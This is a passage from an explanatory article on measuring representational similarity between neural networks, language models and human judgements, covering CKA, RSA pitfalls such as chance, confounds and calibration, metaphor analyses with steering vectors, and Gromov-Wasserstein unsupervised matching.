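Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative of RSA that Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019 for comparing networks. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes its linear version as the de facto standard in machine learning. Linear CKA compares tables of similarities. To build such a table, we subtract the average activation vector from every vector, then take the dot product of each pair of items (multiply matching coordinates and add the results). If K is the table for one system and L the table for the other,

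CKA = Σ K(i,j) L(i,j) / √( Σ K(i,j)² × Σ L(i,j)² ),

where the sums run over all i and j, including each item paired with itself. The score doesn't change if we rotate either set of vectors or multiply all of them by the same number. Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with a different measure of similarity.

CKA uses the sizes of the similarities, whereas Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the distances. For the four animals, we can convert the squared ratings into a similarity table with a standard formula from multidimensional scaling, a method that places items as points so that their distances match given dissimilarities as well as possible. The network then has a CKA of about 0.97 with people. The version with the eagle and the shark swapped scores about −0.06, so CKA treats it as unrelated to the human structure, whereas Spearman's correlation of −1 shows that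 it is the reverse. (Linear CKA between two sets of vectors can't be negative. It can be slightly negative here because no set of points has exactly the distances that people gave.)

### Image networks at different levels of abstraction

A single correlation over a mixed set of objects can hide large differences between kinds of comparison. Muttenthaler and colleagues used odd-one-out judgements to separate three kinds of comparison in their study of abstraction levels. An odd-one-out test is less demanding than a full correlation, since the network only has to get the closest of three pairs right.

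| Items in the triplet | Networks before extra training | Networks after extra training | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| On both sides of a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before the extra training, many of the networks could tell when one picture came from a different category, but they were much worse at relating broad categories to each other. A standard image classifier scored 36% on that task, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Two older multimodal models from Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better image networks.

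For the extra training, Muttenthaler and colleagues first transformed a vision model's vectors linearly so that they predicted people's odd-one-out judgements in THINGS. This "teacher" matched 61.7% of people's choices, close to the ceiling of about 67%. They used it to label triplets of photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, and trained other networks to reproduce the labels. The training moved the networks' vectors for pictures from the same category closer together and those for pictures from very different categories further apart. Some networks then scored higher than the agreement between people, which is possible because the correct answer was the majority's choice and individuals often disagree with the majority.

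After the extra training, the networks' uncertainty about triplets also matched people's more closely. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured a network's uncertainty by how close the three similarities in a triplet were to being equal, and people's uncertainty by how long they took to answer. For broadly different categories, the correlation between the two measures rose from at most 0.18 before the extra training to about 0.5 afterwards.

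The results after training show that image networks can learn the human arrangement of broad categories, but not that they arrive at it by themselves, because the teacher had learned it from people.

### Which dimensions carry the match

Mahner and colleagues looked for the sources of agreement in a single RSA score. They compared similarity matrices for people and the image classifier VGG-16, each computed from embeddings fitted to odd-one-out choices, and found a correlation of 0.55. The agreement was spread over many dimensions, since it took 40 of the network's 70 to account for 95% of it.

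They then paired each of the 68 human dimensions with the network dimension that correlated with it most strongly. A few pairs reached correlations as high as 0.80, but most were lower, and even good matches could be misleading. People's animal dimension had high values for animals in general, but the corresponding network dimension had very low values for some animals and high values for some cages, mesh and natural objects. A researcher who looked only at the pictures with the highest values on both would have seen animals and might have concluded that the dimensions were the same.

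Similar choices could also have different causes. Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time from each embedding and measured how much the predicted choice changed. In a sizeable fraction of triplets, people and the network picked the same odd one out, but the most important dimension for people was what the things were, while for the network it was how they looked. CLIP, a network trained to match images with descriptions, was also biased towards appearance, but less strongly.

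A global score can also be too low. Suppose we multiply the first unit's activation in the four-animal network by four. The two units still carry the same information, but the first now has much more influence on the distances. The Spearman correlation with the human ratings falls from 0.943 to 0.314.

Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing dimensions separately. They asked models that accept both images and text to rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs. Multidimensional scaling turned the ratings into points in eight dimensions, which the team rotated and stretched to fit the dimensions of human perception. Fitting such a transformation creates problems that linear probes share. For OpenAI's model GPT-4o, the correlation with people was 0.93 for lightness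 and 0.91 for shininess, but only 0.32 for the difference between red and green. With ten dimensions, the red-green correlation rose to 0.80, so the model's ratings did contain information about hue that the smaller space had mostly left out.

Sanders and colleagues also used the points to predict how people who had learned to classify 120 rocks would sort them. The spaces built from ratings by GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 Scout predicted this better than one built from human similarity ratings. Most pairs had only one or two human ratings, and Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models may have captured a less noisy version of the human structure, so the better predictions don't necessarily mean that the models understood the rocks better than people. These results are based on the models' answers, but the team used activation vectors for two image networks, ResNet-50 and a version of CLIP,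 and found almost no match with people on the red-green dimension.

### Language models

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, studied the activation vectors of Meta's language model LLaMA3-70B. In each prompt, they showed the model examples of descriptions and their words, then gave it a new description, such as "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky", and asked for the word. They used the vector from which the model predicted the word as its representation of the concept.

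The number of examples in the prompt affected the structure. Xu and colleagues used RSA to compare the vectors the model produced after fewer examples with those it produced after 120. The score was 0.80 with one example and 0.97 with 24. A study that used only one prompt might therefore have measured something particular to that prompt. They also used RSA to compare LLaMA3-70B with other language models. Models whose structure matched LLaMA3-70B's more closely tended to do better on tests of language understanding and reasoning (ρ = 0.83).

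With enough examples, the similarities between LLaMA3-70B's vectors had a rank correlation of 0.78 with human ratings of word pairs from SimLex-999, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older word embedding. The model did less well on the THINGS odd-one-out judgements, where it matched 52.4% of human choices. FastText matched 43.5%, and the ceiling was about 67%. People saw pictures in that task, while the model had only descriptions, so part of the gap could come from details missing from the descriptions.

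RSA can also compare relations among properties instead of objects. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) studied 766 Mandarin verbs and nouns from spoken stories. Twenty people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated each word on ten dimensions, including animacy, emotion, space and time. The matrices compared these dimensions, treating two as similar if the same words scored high on both, for example if words for living things also tended to score high on socialness. Each matrix has only 45 pairs, and the models' matrices record their answers, not their activation vectors.

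All four newer or larger models matched people better than GPT-3.5 did. The match improved with model size, but size explained only about 16% of the variation in scores. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its models, so Hong and colleagues ranked them using outside estimates. Animacy stood apart from the other dimensions in the models' matrices, whereas space was the most distinct in the human matrix.

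Hong and colleagues then asked whether the ratings helped explain why listeners' brain activity follows a speaker's. They recorded one person telling eight stories and 22 people listening to them, using magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. They used the ratings to estimate how the speaker's brain responded to each dimension, and from this predicted the listeners' activity. Human and model ratings predicted it about equally well overall, but the contributions of the separate dimensions differed between models and people, most of all for animacy. Emotion had the least overlap with the human ratings' predictions, and larger models did no better on it. Model ratings could therefore predict brain activity as well as human ratings did while differing in structure, much as VGG-16 could make the same choice as people for different reasons.

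### Relations between distant domains

People also connect concepts from domains that have little in common. They match boiling water with 100 °C, and compare attacking a position in a war to criticising one in an argument. Cowley and colleagues used RSA to test whether the arrangement of concepts in one domain of a language model matches their arrangement in another. Both matrices come from the same model, and people supply the pairing of items between the domains.

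Their main model was Gemma-2-2b-it, a version of the model in Zhang and colleagues' autoencoder study. For each concept, they took 72 prompts and averaged the model's activations over text that expressed the concept, subtracted the average over text that didn't, and scaled the result to length 1. The resulting vector is called a steering vector because adding it to the activations while the model writes should make the concept appear in the text. The texts about water contained no numerical temperatures, and the texts about temperatures contained no water words.

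Cowley and colleagues compared changes between concepts, which they call moves. If v(x) and v(y) are the steering vectors of two concepts in the same domain, the move from x to y is

m(x→y) = v(y) − v(x).

Subtracting one vector from the other removes whatever they share. For example, the difference from icy water to boiling water should contain less about water in general and more about temperature. It corresponds to the change from 1 °C to 100 °C.

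The team arranged 18 water words on three scales from cold to hot. One scale ran from ice to steam with words such as "slush" and "fog" in between, another covered precipitation, and the third ran from icy water to boiling water. They assigned each word a temperature, such as −3 °C for frost, and took every move from a colder word to a warmer one on the same scale. This gave 49 moves and 1,176 pairs of moves. They calculated the cosine distance between the moves in each pair, did the same for the matching temperatures, and took the Spearman correlation between the two lists of distances. If the move from icy to boiling water is closer to the move from cold to hot water than to the move from cool to warm water, the corresponding temperature moves should show the same pattern.

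At layer 10, the correlation was 0.62 in Celsius. As a baseline, Cowley and colleagues shuffled which word went with which temperature and rebuilt the moves. The shuffled correlations averaged 0.31, and 95% of them were below about 0.41. The average is above zero because two moves that start or end at the same concept contain the same vector, so they tend to be similar whatever the pairing. In Fahrenheit, the correlation was also 0.62, against a shuffled average of 0.30, and the correlation was higher than chance at all nine layers the team tested.

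The evidence is against the simple explanation that both domains use one "warmer" direction in the model. A water move and its matching temperature move had an average cosine similarity of 0.07, so they were nearly at right angles. Even within a domain, the moves had an average cosine of only 0.16 for water and 0.24 for Celsius temperatures. The two domains therefore had partly the same arrangement but along different directions, as in Shepard and Chipman's second-order isomorphism. Shared autoencoder units couldn't explain the match either. Boiling water and 100 °C had none of their 20 most active units in common, and on average matching concepts shared barely more units than mismatched ones.

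Cowley and colleagues also compared the steering vectors themselves, without forming moves. The correlation for Celsius at layer 10 was 0.33, compared with 0.62 for moves. Shuffled correlations averaged zero in this test, so both scores were roughly 0.3 above their baselines. The advantage of moves was clearer for metaphors.

The team tested three well-known metaphors: importance is size, argument is war, and ideas are food. They represented each with 9 to 12 word pairs, such as "huge" and "important", "attack" and "criticise", or "digest" and "comprehend". The texts used each word only in its literal sense, so "attack" always meant an armed assault. In Gemma, the match between moves was higher than chance for all three metaphors at all four layers tested. A direct comparison of the steering vectors detected only the link between importance and size.

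"Argument is war" was the most robust of the three results, remaining significant at most layers even without the half of the pairs whose vectors steered the model least well. "Ideas are food" lost its significance at layer 10 when the team removed a single pair, "swallow" and "accept". "Importance is size" was more robust than "Ideas are food", but both of its lists are ordered scales, and the instructions for generating the texts included each word's neighbours on its scale. Shuffling the words destroys this order, so a significant result doesn't show whether importance has a special connection with size or would match any scale running from little to much.

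Matching moves in the metaphors had only slightly similar directions, with average cosines between 0.07 and 0.25. These averages were still above the 95th percentile for shuffled pairings at every layer, so shared directions could explain a small part of the match.

Cowley and colleagues also tested an analogy between professions, using the same six roles for medicine, law, dentistry, real estate and teaching. A doctor, a patient and a clinic, for example, correspond to a lawyer, a client and a law firm. The correlations between professions were all between 0.77 and 0.92, higher than the 0.62 for water and temperature. But shuffling the roles also produced very high correlations, so only two of the ten pairs, medicine with dentistry and law with teaching, were significantly above chance at layer 10. Medicine and law had a correlation of 0.84 but a p-value of 0.149.

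Cowley and colleagues suspect that the vectors for different professions are too similar. Their average cosine similarity was 0.76, compared with 0.87 for vectors within a profession, so other similarities may have masked the analogy. Having only six roles also weakened the test, because they give just 15 moves and 720 possible pairings.

Two larger models, OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B, gave similar results. In both, the temperature match was above chance at all nine layers, and the metaphors "importance is size" and "argument is war" were above chance at all four layers tested. "Ideas are food" was significant at two of the four layers in OLMo and three of the four in Qwen. Again, only two or three pairs of professions passed. Cowley and colleagues think that arranging distant domains in the same way lets a model compare them through a simple map. They haven't tested whether the models do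 this, which they say would require evidence about the models' internal computations.

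## What a high similarity score does not establish

The four-animal network has a Spearman correlation of 0.943 with people. It is tempting to conclude that it has the same concepts as people and represents them in the same way, but the argument needs more than the correlation:

1. The dissimilarity matrices of the two systems correlate highly.
2. Unrelated systems would not reach so high a score.
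3. The match comes from the concepts, not from some other property of the items in the test.
4. The features that matter to each system have a noticeable effect on its distances.
5. Systems with the same arrangement of distances compute the same things, and systems that compute the same things have the same arrangement.
6. The network therefore represents the same concepts as people, in the same way.

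Some researchers compare a network with people indirectly, through a third system such as another network. They assume that if the first network matches the third system, and the third system matches people, then the first network matches people too.

### Chance

Two unrelated systems can have a similarity score well above zero. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) attribute this to the number of units in a layer (its width) and the number of layers that researchers search for a match.

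Width affects measures such as CKA. Shi and colleagues give a formula for the average CKA over all possible ways of pairing the items:

√(P × Q) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of items, and P and Q are the effective numbers of dimensions in which the two systems' vectors vary. If a system's vectors vary equally in ten directions, this number is 10. If they vary almost entirely in one direction, it is close to 1. For the four animals, it is about 1.5 for the network and 1.3 for people, so the average CKA over the 24 pairings is 0.46. The network's score of 0.97 should be compared with 0.46, not with zero. The correlations used in RSA don't have this problem, because they average exactly zero over the 24 pairings.

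Wider layers usually have more effective dimensions, which raises the CKA expected by chance. If two layers of d units contain only independent random numbers, their average CKA over n items is about d/(n + d). This is about 0.89 when there are eight times as many units as items, the highest ratio in Gröger and colleagues' comparison of real models. Trained networks have fewer effective dimensions than units, so their chance scores are lower.

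Neighbour overlap has a chance level of k/(n − 1), regardless of width. After shuffling, an item's k nearest neighbours in one system are a random selection from the n − 1 others, so each has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being a neighbour in the other system. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, the chance level is about 0.01.

Searching over layers raises scores for the same reason as trying many measures or cut-offs. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best score. Gröger and colleagues filled the layers of imaginary models with random numbers and found that the best CKA was higher with 128 layers per model than with two. Human ratings have no layers, but there are still more chances for a match with a deep network than with a shallow one. This problem affects RSA as much as CKA.

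Gröger and colleagues propose correcting both problems by calibration. They shuffle the items 200 times and find a threshold t that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If the original score s is above the threshold, the calibrated score is

(s − t) / (1 − t),

and otherwise it is zero. A perfect score of 1 stays at 1. If the reported score is the best over all layers, the researcher must search all the layers again after each shuffle. Calibrating every pair of layers separately and then picking the best does not fully correct for the search.

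### The dispute over convergence

Gröger and colleagues used calibration to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that large models are converging on one structure. They compared 204 pairs of image networks and language models on 1,024 pictures and their captions. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with image networks was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. When they measured neighbour overlap instead of CKA, the correlation stayed near 0.85 after calibration.

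A version of CKA that is sensitive only to short distances showed no match after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that more capable models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, two networks could both place robins near eagles but arrange birds, fish and furniture quite differently.

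Shi and colleagues reply that calibration can remove the trend. When researchers calibrate the best score over all layers, they base the threshold on the highest chance score, which may come from different layers than the best score. If the threshold grows faster than the score as models get larger, calibration can rank a larger model below a smaller one. For example, a small model with a score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20 has a calibrated score of 0.375, while a larger model with a score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.45 has a calibrated score of 0.27.

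Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. For each family, they calculated the rank correlation between model size and the best CKA with an image network, then averaged over the image networks.

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

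In the Pythia family, the score rose by 0.024 each time the parameter count doubled, while the threshold rose by only 0.0063, so the trend remained. In the other three families, the highest chance score grew at least as fast as the raw score. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of each model, the calibrated trend had the same direction as the original in all four families. A corrected version of CKA with an average chance score of zero also kept its trend, changing by no more than 0.06.

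The reversal for LLaMA-1 is the most dramatic result in the table, but it is weak evidence by itself. Shi and colleagues used only three sizes of the model, which can be ranked in six orders, so no p-value could be below 1/6. Two of their predictions also failed. They expected calibration to weaken the trend for Pythia, but it did not. They also expected the LLaMA-1 trend to keep its direction if they calibrated each pair of layers before choosing the best pair, but it reversed to −0.88.

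The results with fixed layers are better evidence that the loss of the trend depends on the search over layers. They don't show that large models are converging on the same distances. Shi and colleagues leave that question open, and Gröger and colleagues say they report whether there is calibrated evidence for convergence and don't claim to prove or disprove it. Searching all the layers and reporting the best raw CKA is unreliable on either account.

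### The choice of items

A score can be far above chance because of something other than the concepts. If every photograph of a bird has sky behind it and every photograph of a fish has water, a network that registers only the background gives both birds one vector and both fish another. Its Spearman correlation with the human ratings is 0.83, although it has no information about animals.

The problem shows up if we change two photographs, so that the eagle is flying low over a lake and an angler is holding the trout up against the sky. The network then groups the robin with the trout and the eagle with the shark, and the correlation falls to exactly zero. The human ratings stay the same, because people were rating the animals.

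In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024) used simulations to investigate this kind of problem in comparisons between image networks and the visual cortex. They argue that high RSA scores are easy to obtain, and that this is why researchers describe high-scoring networks as good models of biological vision even though networks fail to account for the results of most vision experiments in psychology.

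Even networks with random weights can get a high similarity score, because similar inputs tend to produce similar activation vectors, especially in early layers. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by adding large amounts of noise to the weights of an image classifier, ResNet-18. On 20 small photographs, the first layers of the random networks had a CKA score of 0.99. The score was only 0.95 between the original classifier and a version trained further on similar pictures, although these two should have had more in common.

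Their correction uses a third table, which records how similar the raw images are. They use regression to estimate how much of each network's similarity table this table predicts, then subtract that part. The score fell to 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained pair, so the trained pair now scored higher, as expected.

The correction worked best in early layers. Cui and colleagues also tested whether pairs of networks trained on two different image collections scored higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, the corrected CKA distinguished all 50 trained pairs from random ones. The original CKA distinguished 28% of them or none, depending on how the team made the random networks. In the last four blocks, neither version distinguished more than a few percent.

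The correction could also remove too much when a network is compared with people. Robins and eagles look alike, and their appearance may be part of why people group them together. Subtracting everything predictable from the raw images would then remove some of the human structure along with the confound.

A symmetrical set of items can also confound similarity scores. For example, the set of all compass directions stays the same if we rotate every direction by the same angle. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four neurons that respond to directions on a circle. Their preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative.

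If the neurons prefer north, east, south and west, each of these directions activates only one neuron. The vectors for any two directions have a dot product of zero, so north is as different from east as from south. If we turn all the preferred directions by 45 degrees, each of the four compass directions activates two neurons equally. North and east now share a neuron, and their dot product is 0.5, while the dot product of north and south is still zero.

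A person would probably rate north as closer to east than to south. The second set of neurons matches this ordering, while in the first, all pairs are equally similar. Yet a linear readout can recover every direction perfectly from either set, so the choice between them makes no difference to a task that treats all directions alike. It could matter for a task that gives some directions a special role, such as recognising when an object is upright.

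Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that such a change preserves every similarity only if it rotates or reflects the activation vectors, which it doesn't do in many nonlinear systems. They also found that the similarity matrix can drift during training as the preferred directions move, so a low score can be misleading too. They observed this drift in networks trained to encode images, where the symmetry was not explicit in the data.

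### Features that hardly affect the distances

Even with well-chosen items, the distances may reflect only some of what a network computes. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to answer two unrelated questions about lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether a particular entry was 1, and the hard question was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to answer both perfectly, even for new lists.

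In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) then measured how much of the variance in the activation vectors each answer explained. They examined the layer just before the output, where a network only has to read off the two answers. The easy answer explained over 50% of the variance and the hard answer about 5%. A feature's share of the variance is also its share of the average squared distance between two vectors, so the easy answer had about ten times as much influence on the squared distances.

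RSA then gives a misleading picture of which networks are alike. A network that answered both an easy and a hard question looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question and very different from one trained only on the hard question. In another comparison, networks that answered several hard questions looked less like each other than like networks that answered only easy ones.

The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first, and features learned earlier tend to take up more of the variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest seems to come from the number of ways to compute a hard feature. For example, a network can work out whether exactly one of two entries is 1 by checking that at least one is 1 but not both, or by checking for each of the two acceptable combinations separately. These methods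 produce different intermediate results, so the activation vectors can differ even when the answers are the same.

Other properties unrelated to a feature's importance had similar effects. Features present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, features that came earlier in the model's output usually explained more variance than later ones.

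The bias doesn't always favour simple features. Image networks with shortcut connections between layers (ResNets) represented the shape of single objects more strongly than their colour, although they learned colour first. Some small networks also represented the hard feature slightly more strongly when trained with a common method, Adam, combined with dropout, which randomly switches off units. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias simply by giving hard features more weight.

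A weakly represented feature can still be essential to the output. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answer to the hard question, without changing its answer to the easy one, by shifting the activation vectors along the direction for the hard feature. This shift could be smaller than the one needed to reverse the easy answer.

In pictures of animals, having feathers could be an easy feature and being a top predator a hard one. A network might identify top predators perfectly but still represent an eagle and a robin almost identically. The small distance between them would wrongly suggest that the network doesn't distinguish top predators from other animals. Two networks could also get a high similarity score because they agree on the easy features, even if only one of them can identify top predators.

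The same bias complicates the noise ceiling. Lampinen and colleagues point out that some of the disagreement between people or between brains could come from features that everyone computes but represents differently. A model could then reach the noise ceiling by matching only the features that everyone represents the same way. In their experiments, networks trained on easy questions couldn't answer the hard questions, yet they matched networks trained on hard questions better than those networks matched each other.

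### The same function with different distances

The distances between a network's activations can change without changing its output. For example, we can add a third unit to the four-animal network, with an activation of 10 for the eagle and the trout and 0 for the robin and the shark. If the unit has no connections to later layers, it can't affect the output. But it does change the distances, and the Spearman correlation with people falls from 0.943 to −0.43.

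Conversely, we could keep the original vectors and change the next layer so that the network labels every animal a robin. The correlation would still be 0.943.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) work out how much a network's distances can change. They study two-layer linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix to get the activation vector and by a second matrix to get the output. As in the linear autoencoders described earlier, changing the second matrix can cancel a change to the first. Braun and colleagues derive equations for all pairs of matrices that achieve the lowest possible error on a task.

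Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that learns the position of each item in a hierarchy. Some solutions to this task have similarity matrices that reflect the hierarchy, but others have almost arbitrary ones. They found a solution that performed the task perfectly even though its activation vectors, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant.

The similarity matrix is no longer free to vary if the solution also has to keep certain quantities as small as possible. One such requirement is to minimise the sum of the squared weights. Another is to minimise the size of the activation vectors together with the weights that read them out. Each requirement leads to a single similarity matrix, which depends only on the training data. The two matrices are usually different, so two networks that perform the same function but meet different requirements can still have an imperfect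 RSA score.

Braun and colleagues repeatedly changed the weights of networks without changing what the networks computed. When a comparison involved an unconstrained solution, the RSA score fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. The scores were stable only when both networks met one of the requirements.

Nonlinear networks have the same kind of freedom. Braun and colleagues trained one with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its activations for 1,024 training images until they formed a picture of two elephants. Its predicted labels stayed the same for the whole training set. The researchers also changed its similarity matrix without changing its outputs at all, for example by adding units that had no effect on later layers, like the third unit in the four-animal network.

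Braun and colleagues chose these solutions deliberately, so the elephants aren't evidence that ordinary training produces such arbitrary arrangements. When the digit network was trained from small initial weights, its similarity matrix reflected the task. Their theory may explain why. If a linear network has to keep working when its weights change slightly at random, the best solutions all have the same similarity matrix. Requiring robustness to input noise or good performance on new data doesn't make the matrix unique.

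Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of how little the pattern of a representation may reveal about a computation. This kind of encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Decrypting the result gives the same answer as calculating with the original numbers, so the relations of arithmetic are preserved. But a secure scheme hides which numbers are close together, so a table of distances between encrypted numbers would look random. A system can therefore preserve some relations exactly even though representational similarity analysis (RSA) finds no match.

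A match in distances also doesn't show how each system produces them. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024), a philosophy paper, argues that different similarity measures pick out different mechanisms in networks and brains, and that RSA doesn't determine which of these matters for recognising objects. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* argues that standard alignment measures can't distinguish networks that share internal circuits from networks that only produce indistinguishable overall results. It reports that a small, unrepresentative group of units can account for the similarity.

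### Why matches don't carry over

Two systems that both correlate well with a third may have nothing in common with each other. For example, a set of 52 animals might contain 13 birds that are top predators, 13 birds that aren't, 13 fish that are and 13 fish that aren't. One system only distinguishes birds from fish, so its dissimilarity is 0 for two birds or two fish and 1 for a bird and a fish. A second system only distinguishes top predators from other animals. A third system's dissimilarity is the sum of the other two.

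| Systems compared | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| Kind only, and both distinctions | 0.70 |
| Both distinctions, and predator only | 0.70 |
| Kind only, and predator only | −0.02 |

The combined system correlates with each of the others for a different reason. If people arranged the animals by kind, one network arranged them by both kind and predation, and a second network arranged them by predation alone, the first network would correlate with people and the second would correlate with the first. The second would still have no information about which animals were birds.

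If two of the correlations among three lists of dissimilarities are 0.7, the third can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. If we subtract its average from each list, the correlation between two lists is the cosine of the angle between them. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45.6 degrees, and two such angles can add up to about 91.1 degrees, whose cosine is −0.02. Two equal correlations would have to be above about 0.71 to guarantee that the third was positive. Many reported scores between people and networks are lower than this, including the 0.55 that Mahner and colleagues found for VGG-16. If a second network had a correlation of 0.9 with VGG-16, its correlation with people could still be anywhere between about 0.13 and 0.86.

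### How defenders of RSA can reply

Some of these problems are reasons to design better experiments. Changing the backgrounds of two photographs was enough to identify the network that registered only sky and water. Dujmovic and colleagues recommend experiments like this, in which a theory guides how the images are changed. A large random collection of photographs is a poor substitute, because the same animals may appear against the same backgrounds throughout. But a controlled experiment can rule out only the confounds that someone has thought of.

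Calibration deals with chance more directly. RSA studies that fix the layer in advance and shuffle the items already have a suitable baseline, and those that search for the best layer can repeat the search after each shuffle. Shi and colleagues' objection applies mainly to claims about how calibrated scores change with model size, so it is no reason to stop checking whether a single score is higher than chance. However, shuffling can't remove a confound such as the background, because it destroys the match with the background as well as the match with the animals. Gröger and colleagues also warn that if the items come in groups, the shuffling has to preserve the relations within the groups.

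Researchers can also compare models instead of interpreting one model's score. If they test several networks on the same pictures with the same measure, a bias that affects all the networks equally won't change their ranking. Muttenthaler and colleagues, for example, compared the same networks before and after training them on human judgements. The networks improved on broad categories, which is hard to attribute to the choice of pictures because the pictures hadn't changed.

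This defence is weaker when the rivals have different biases or share the same dominant features. Very different image networks often match brain activity about equally well. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this may be because networks learn the simplest or most common features whatever their training objective, and those features dominate the activation vectors. The networks would then score nearly the same even if they differed in the more complex features the researcher wanted to compare.

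The last reply is to claim only what the correlation of 0.943 shows, which is that the network's distances put six pairs of animals in nearly the same order as people's ratings do. This description is useful even if the network computes other things that barely affect the distances. Lampinen and colleagues require more before they call an activity pattern a representation. Researchers must be able to read the information from it reliably, and changing it must change the system's behaviour in the expected way.

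Braun and colleagues point out that systems performing the same function could arrange their activations in many ways, so a shared arrangement needs explaining. They suggest the arrangement may have computational advantages, such as tolerating small random changes to the weights. If so, a high similarity score could be evidence that similar pressures shaped two systems, even if it didn't show that they computed the same thing.

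## Matching concepts from their structure alone

To compute the correlation of 0.943 between people and the four-animal network, the researcher has to know which vector belongs to which animal, for example that (0,0) is the robin's and (2,0) is the eagle's. The correlation therefore measures only how well the distances agree when the items are already paired. A harder test, called unsupervised matching, leaves the names out. The researcher searches for the pairing of human items with network items that makes the two structures fit best, and uses the names only afterwards, to count how many items were paired correctly.

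### Gromov-Wasserstein matching

The usual way to run the test is to minimise a quantity called the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. Let D(i,j) be the human dissimilarity between items i and j, and D′(k,l) the distance between items k and l in the network, with both tables rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The search looks for a table of weights, Γ, that makes

Σ (D(i,j) − D′(k,l))² Γ(i,k) Γ(j,l)

as small as possible, where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. Γ(i,k) is the strength of the match between human item i and network item k. For example, if the robin goes with k and the eagle with l, the penalty is the squared difference between the robin–eagle dissimilarity and the distance from k to l. With n items, every row and column of Γ must add up to 1/n, so the human items can't all go to the same network item.

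The assignment is soft, meaning that the robin can have half its weight on one vector and half on another. This lets a computer improve the fit in small steps instead of jumping from one complete pairing to the next. After the fitting, the researcher matches each human item to the network item with the largest weight. The matching rate is the share of human items matched correctly. A random pairing of n items gets one right on average, so the chance level is 1/n.

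The search stops when no small change in the weights improves the fit, even if a very different assignment would fit much better. Checking every pairing is rarely practical, since even ten items can be paired in 3.6 million ways. Researchers therefore start the search from many random assignments. They also add a term that favours spread-out weights, vary its strength, and keep the solution with the lowest distance, measured without that term.

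Restarting the search doesn't always help. *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers, 2025) compared several search methods on a problem with ten classes of picture, small enough that the best pairing can be found with certainty. The best pairing got every class right. A standard soft-assignment method never found it and got 34% of the classes right on average. A low matching rate can therefore mean that the search failed, even when the structures match.

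### Four animals and three equally good pairings

With four animals, we can check all 24 ways to match them. Three of these tie for the highest rank correlation, 0.943. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance distinguishes the three because it uses the sizes of the distances as well as their order. For the table, we divide each list of distances by its largest value, then add up the squared differences over the six pairs of animals.

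| Pairing | Rank correlation | Squared differences | Animals right |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pairing | 0.943 | 0.056 | 4 |
| Robin and eagle exchanged, trout and shark exchanged | 0.943 | 0.069 | 0 |
| Robin and shark exchanged, eagle and trout exchanged | 0.943 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Robin and trout exchanged, eagle and shark exchanged | 0.829 | 0.111 | 0 |

The true pairing has the lowest total, but only by a small margin. If people had rated the eagle and the trout 9 apart instead of 8, the pairing in the second row would have had the lowest total, and the matching rate would have fallen from 100% to zero. A high score for the best pairing is therefore not enough to identify the animals.

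### Near-symmetries

A wrong pairing fits well when exchanging some of the items leaves the structure almost unchanged. In the extreme case, the structure is perfectly symmetric. Suppose that people and a network both arrange the twelve months in an evenly spaced circle. The two structures are isomorphic, but 24 different pairings fit perfectly, because we can turn one circle by any number of months and also flip it over. If the search picks one of these pairings at random, it will get one month in twelve right on average, which is no better than guessing, so a network can fail the test despite an exact match. Real data may contain irregularities that distinguish the months, but the search then depends entirely on these small differences.

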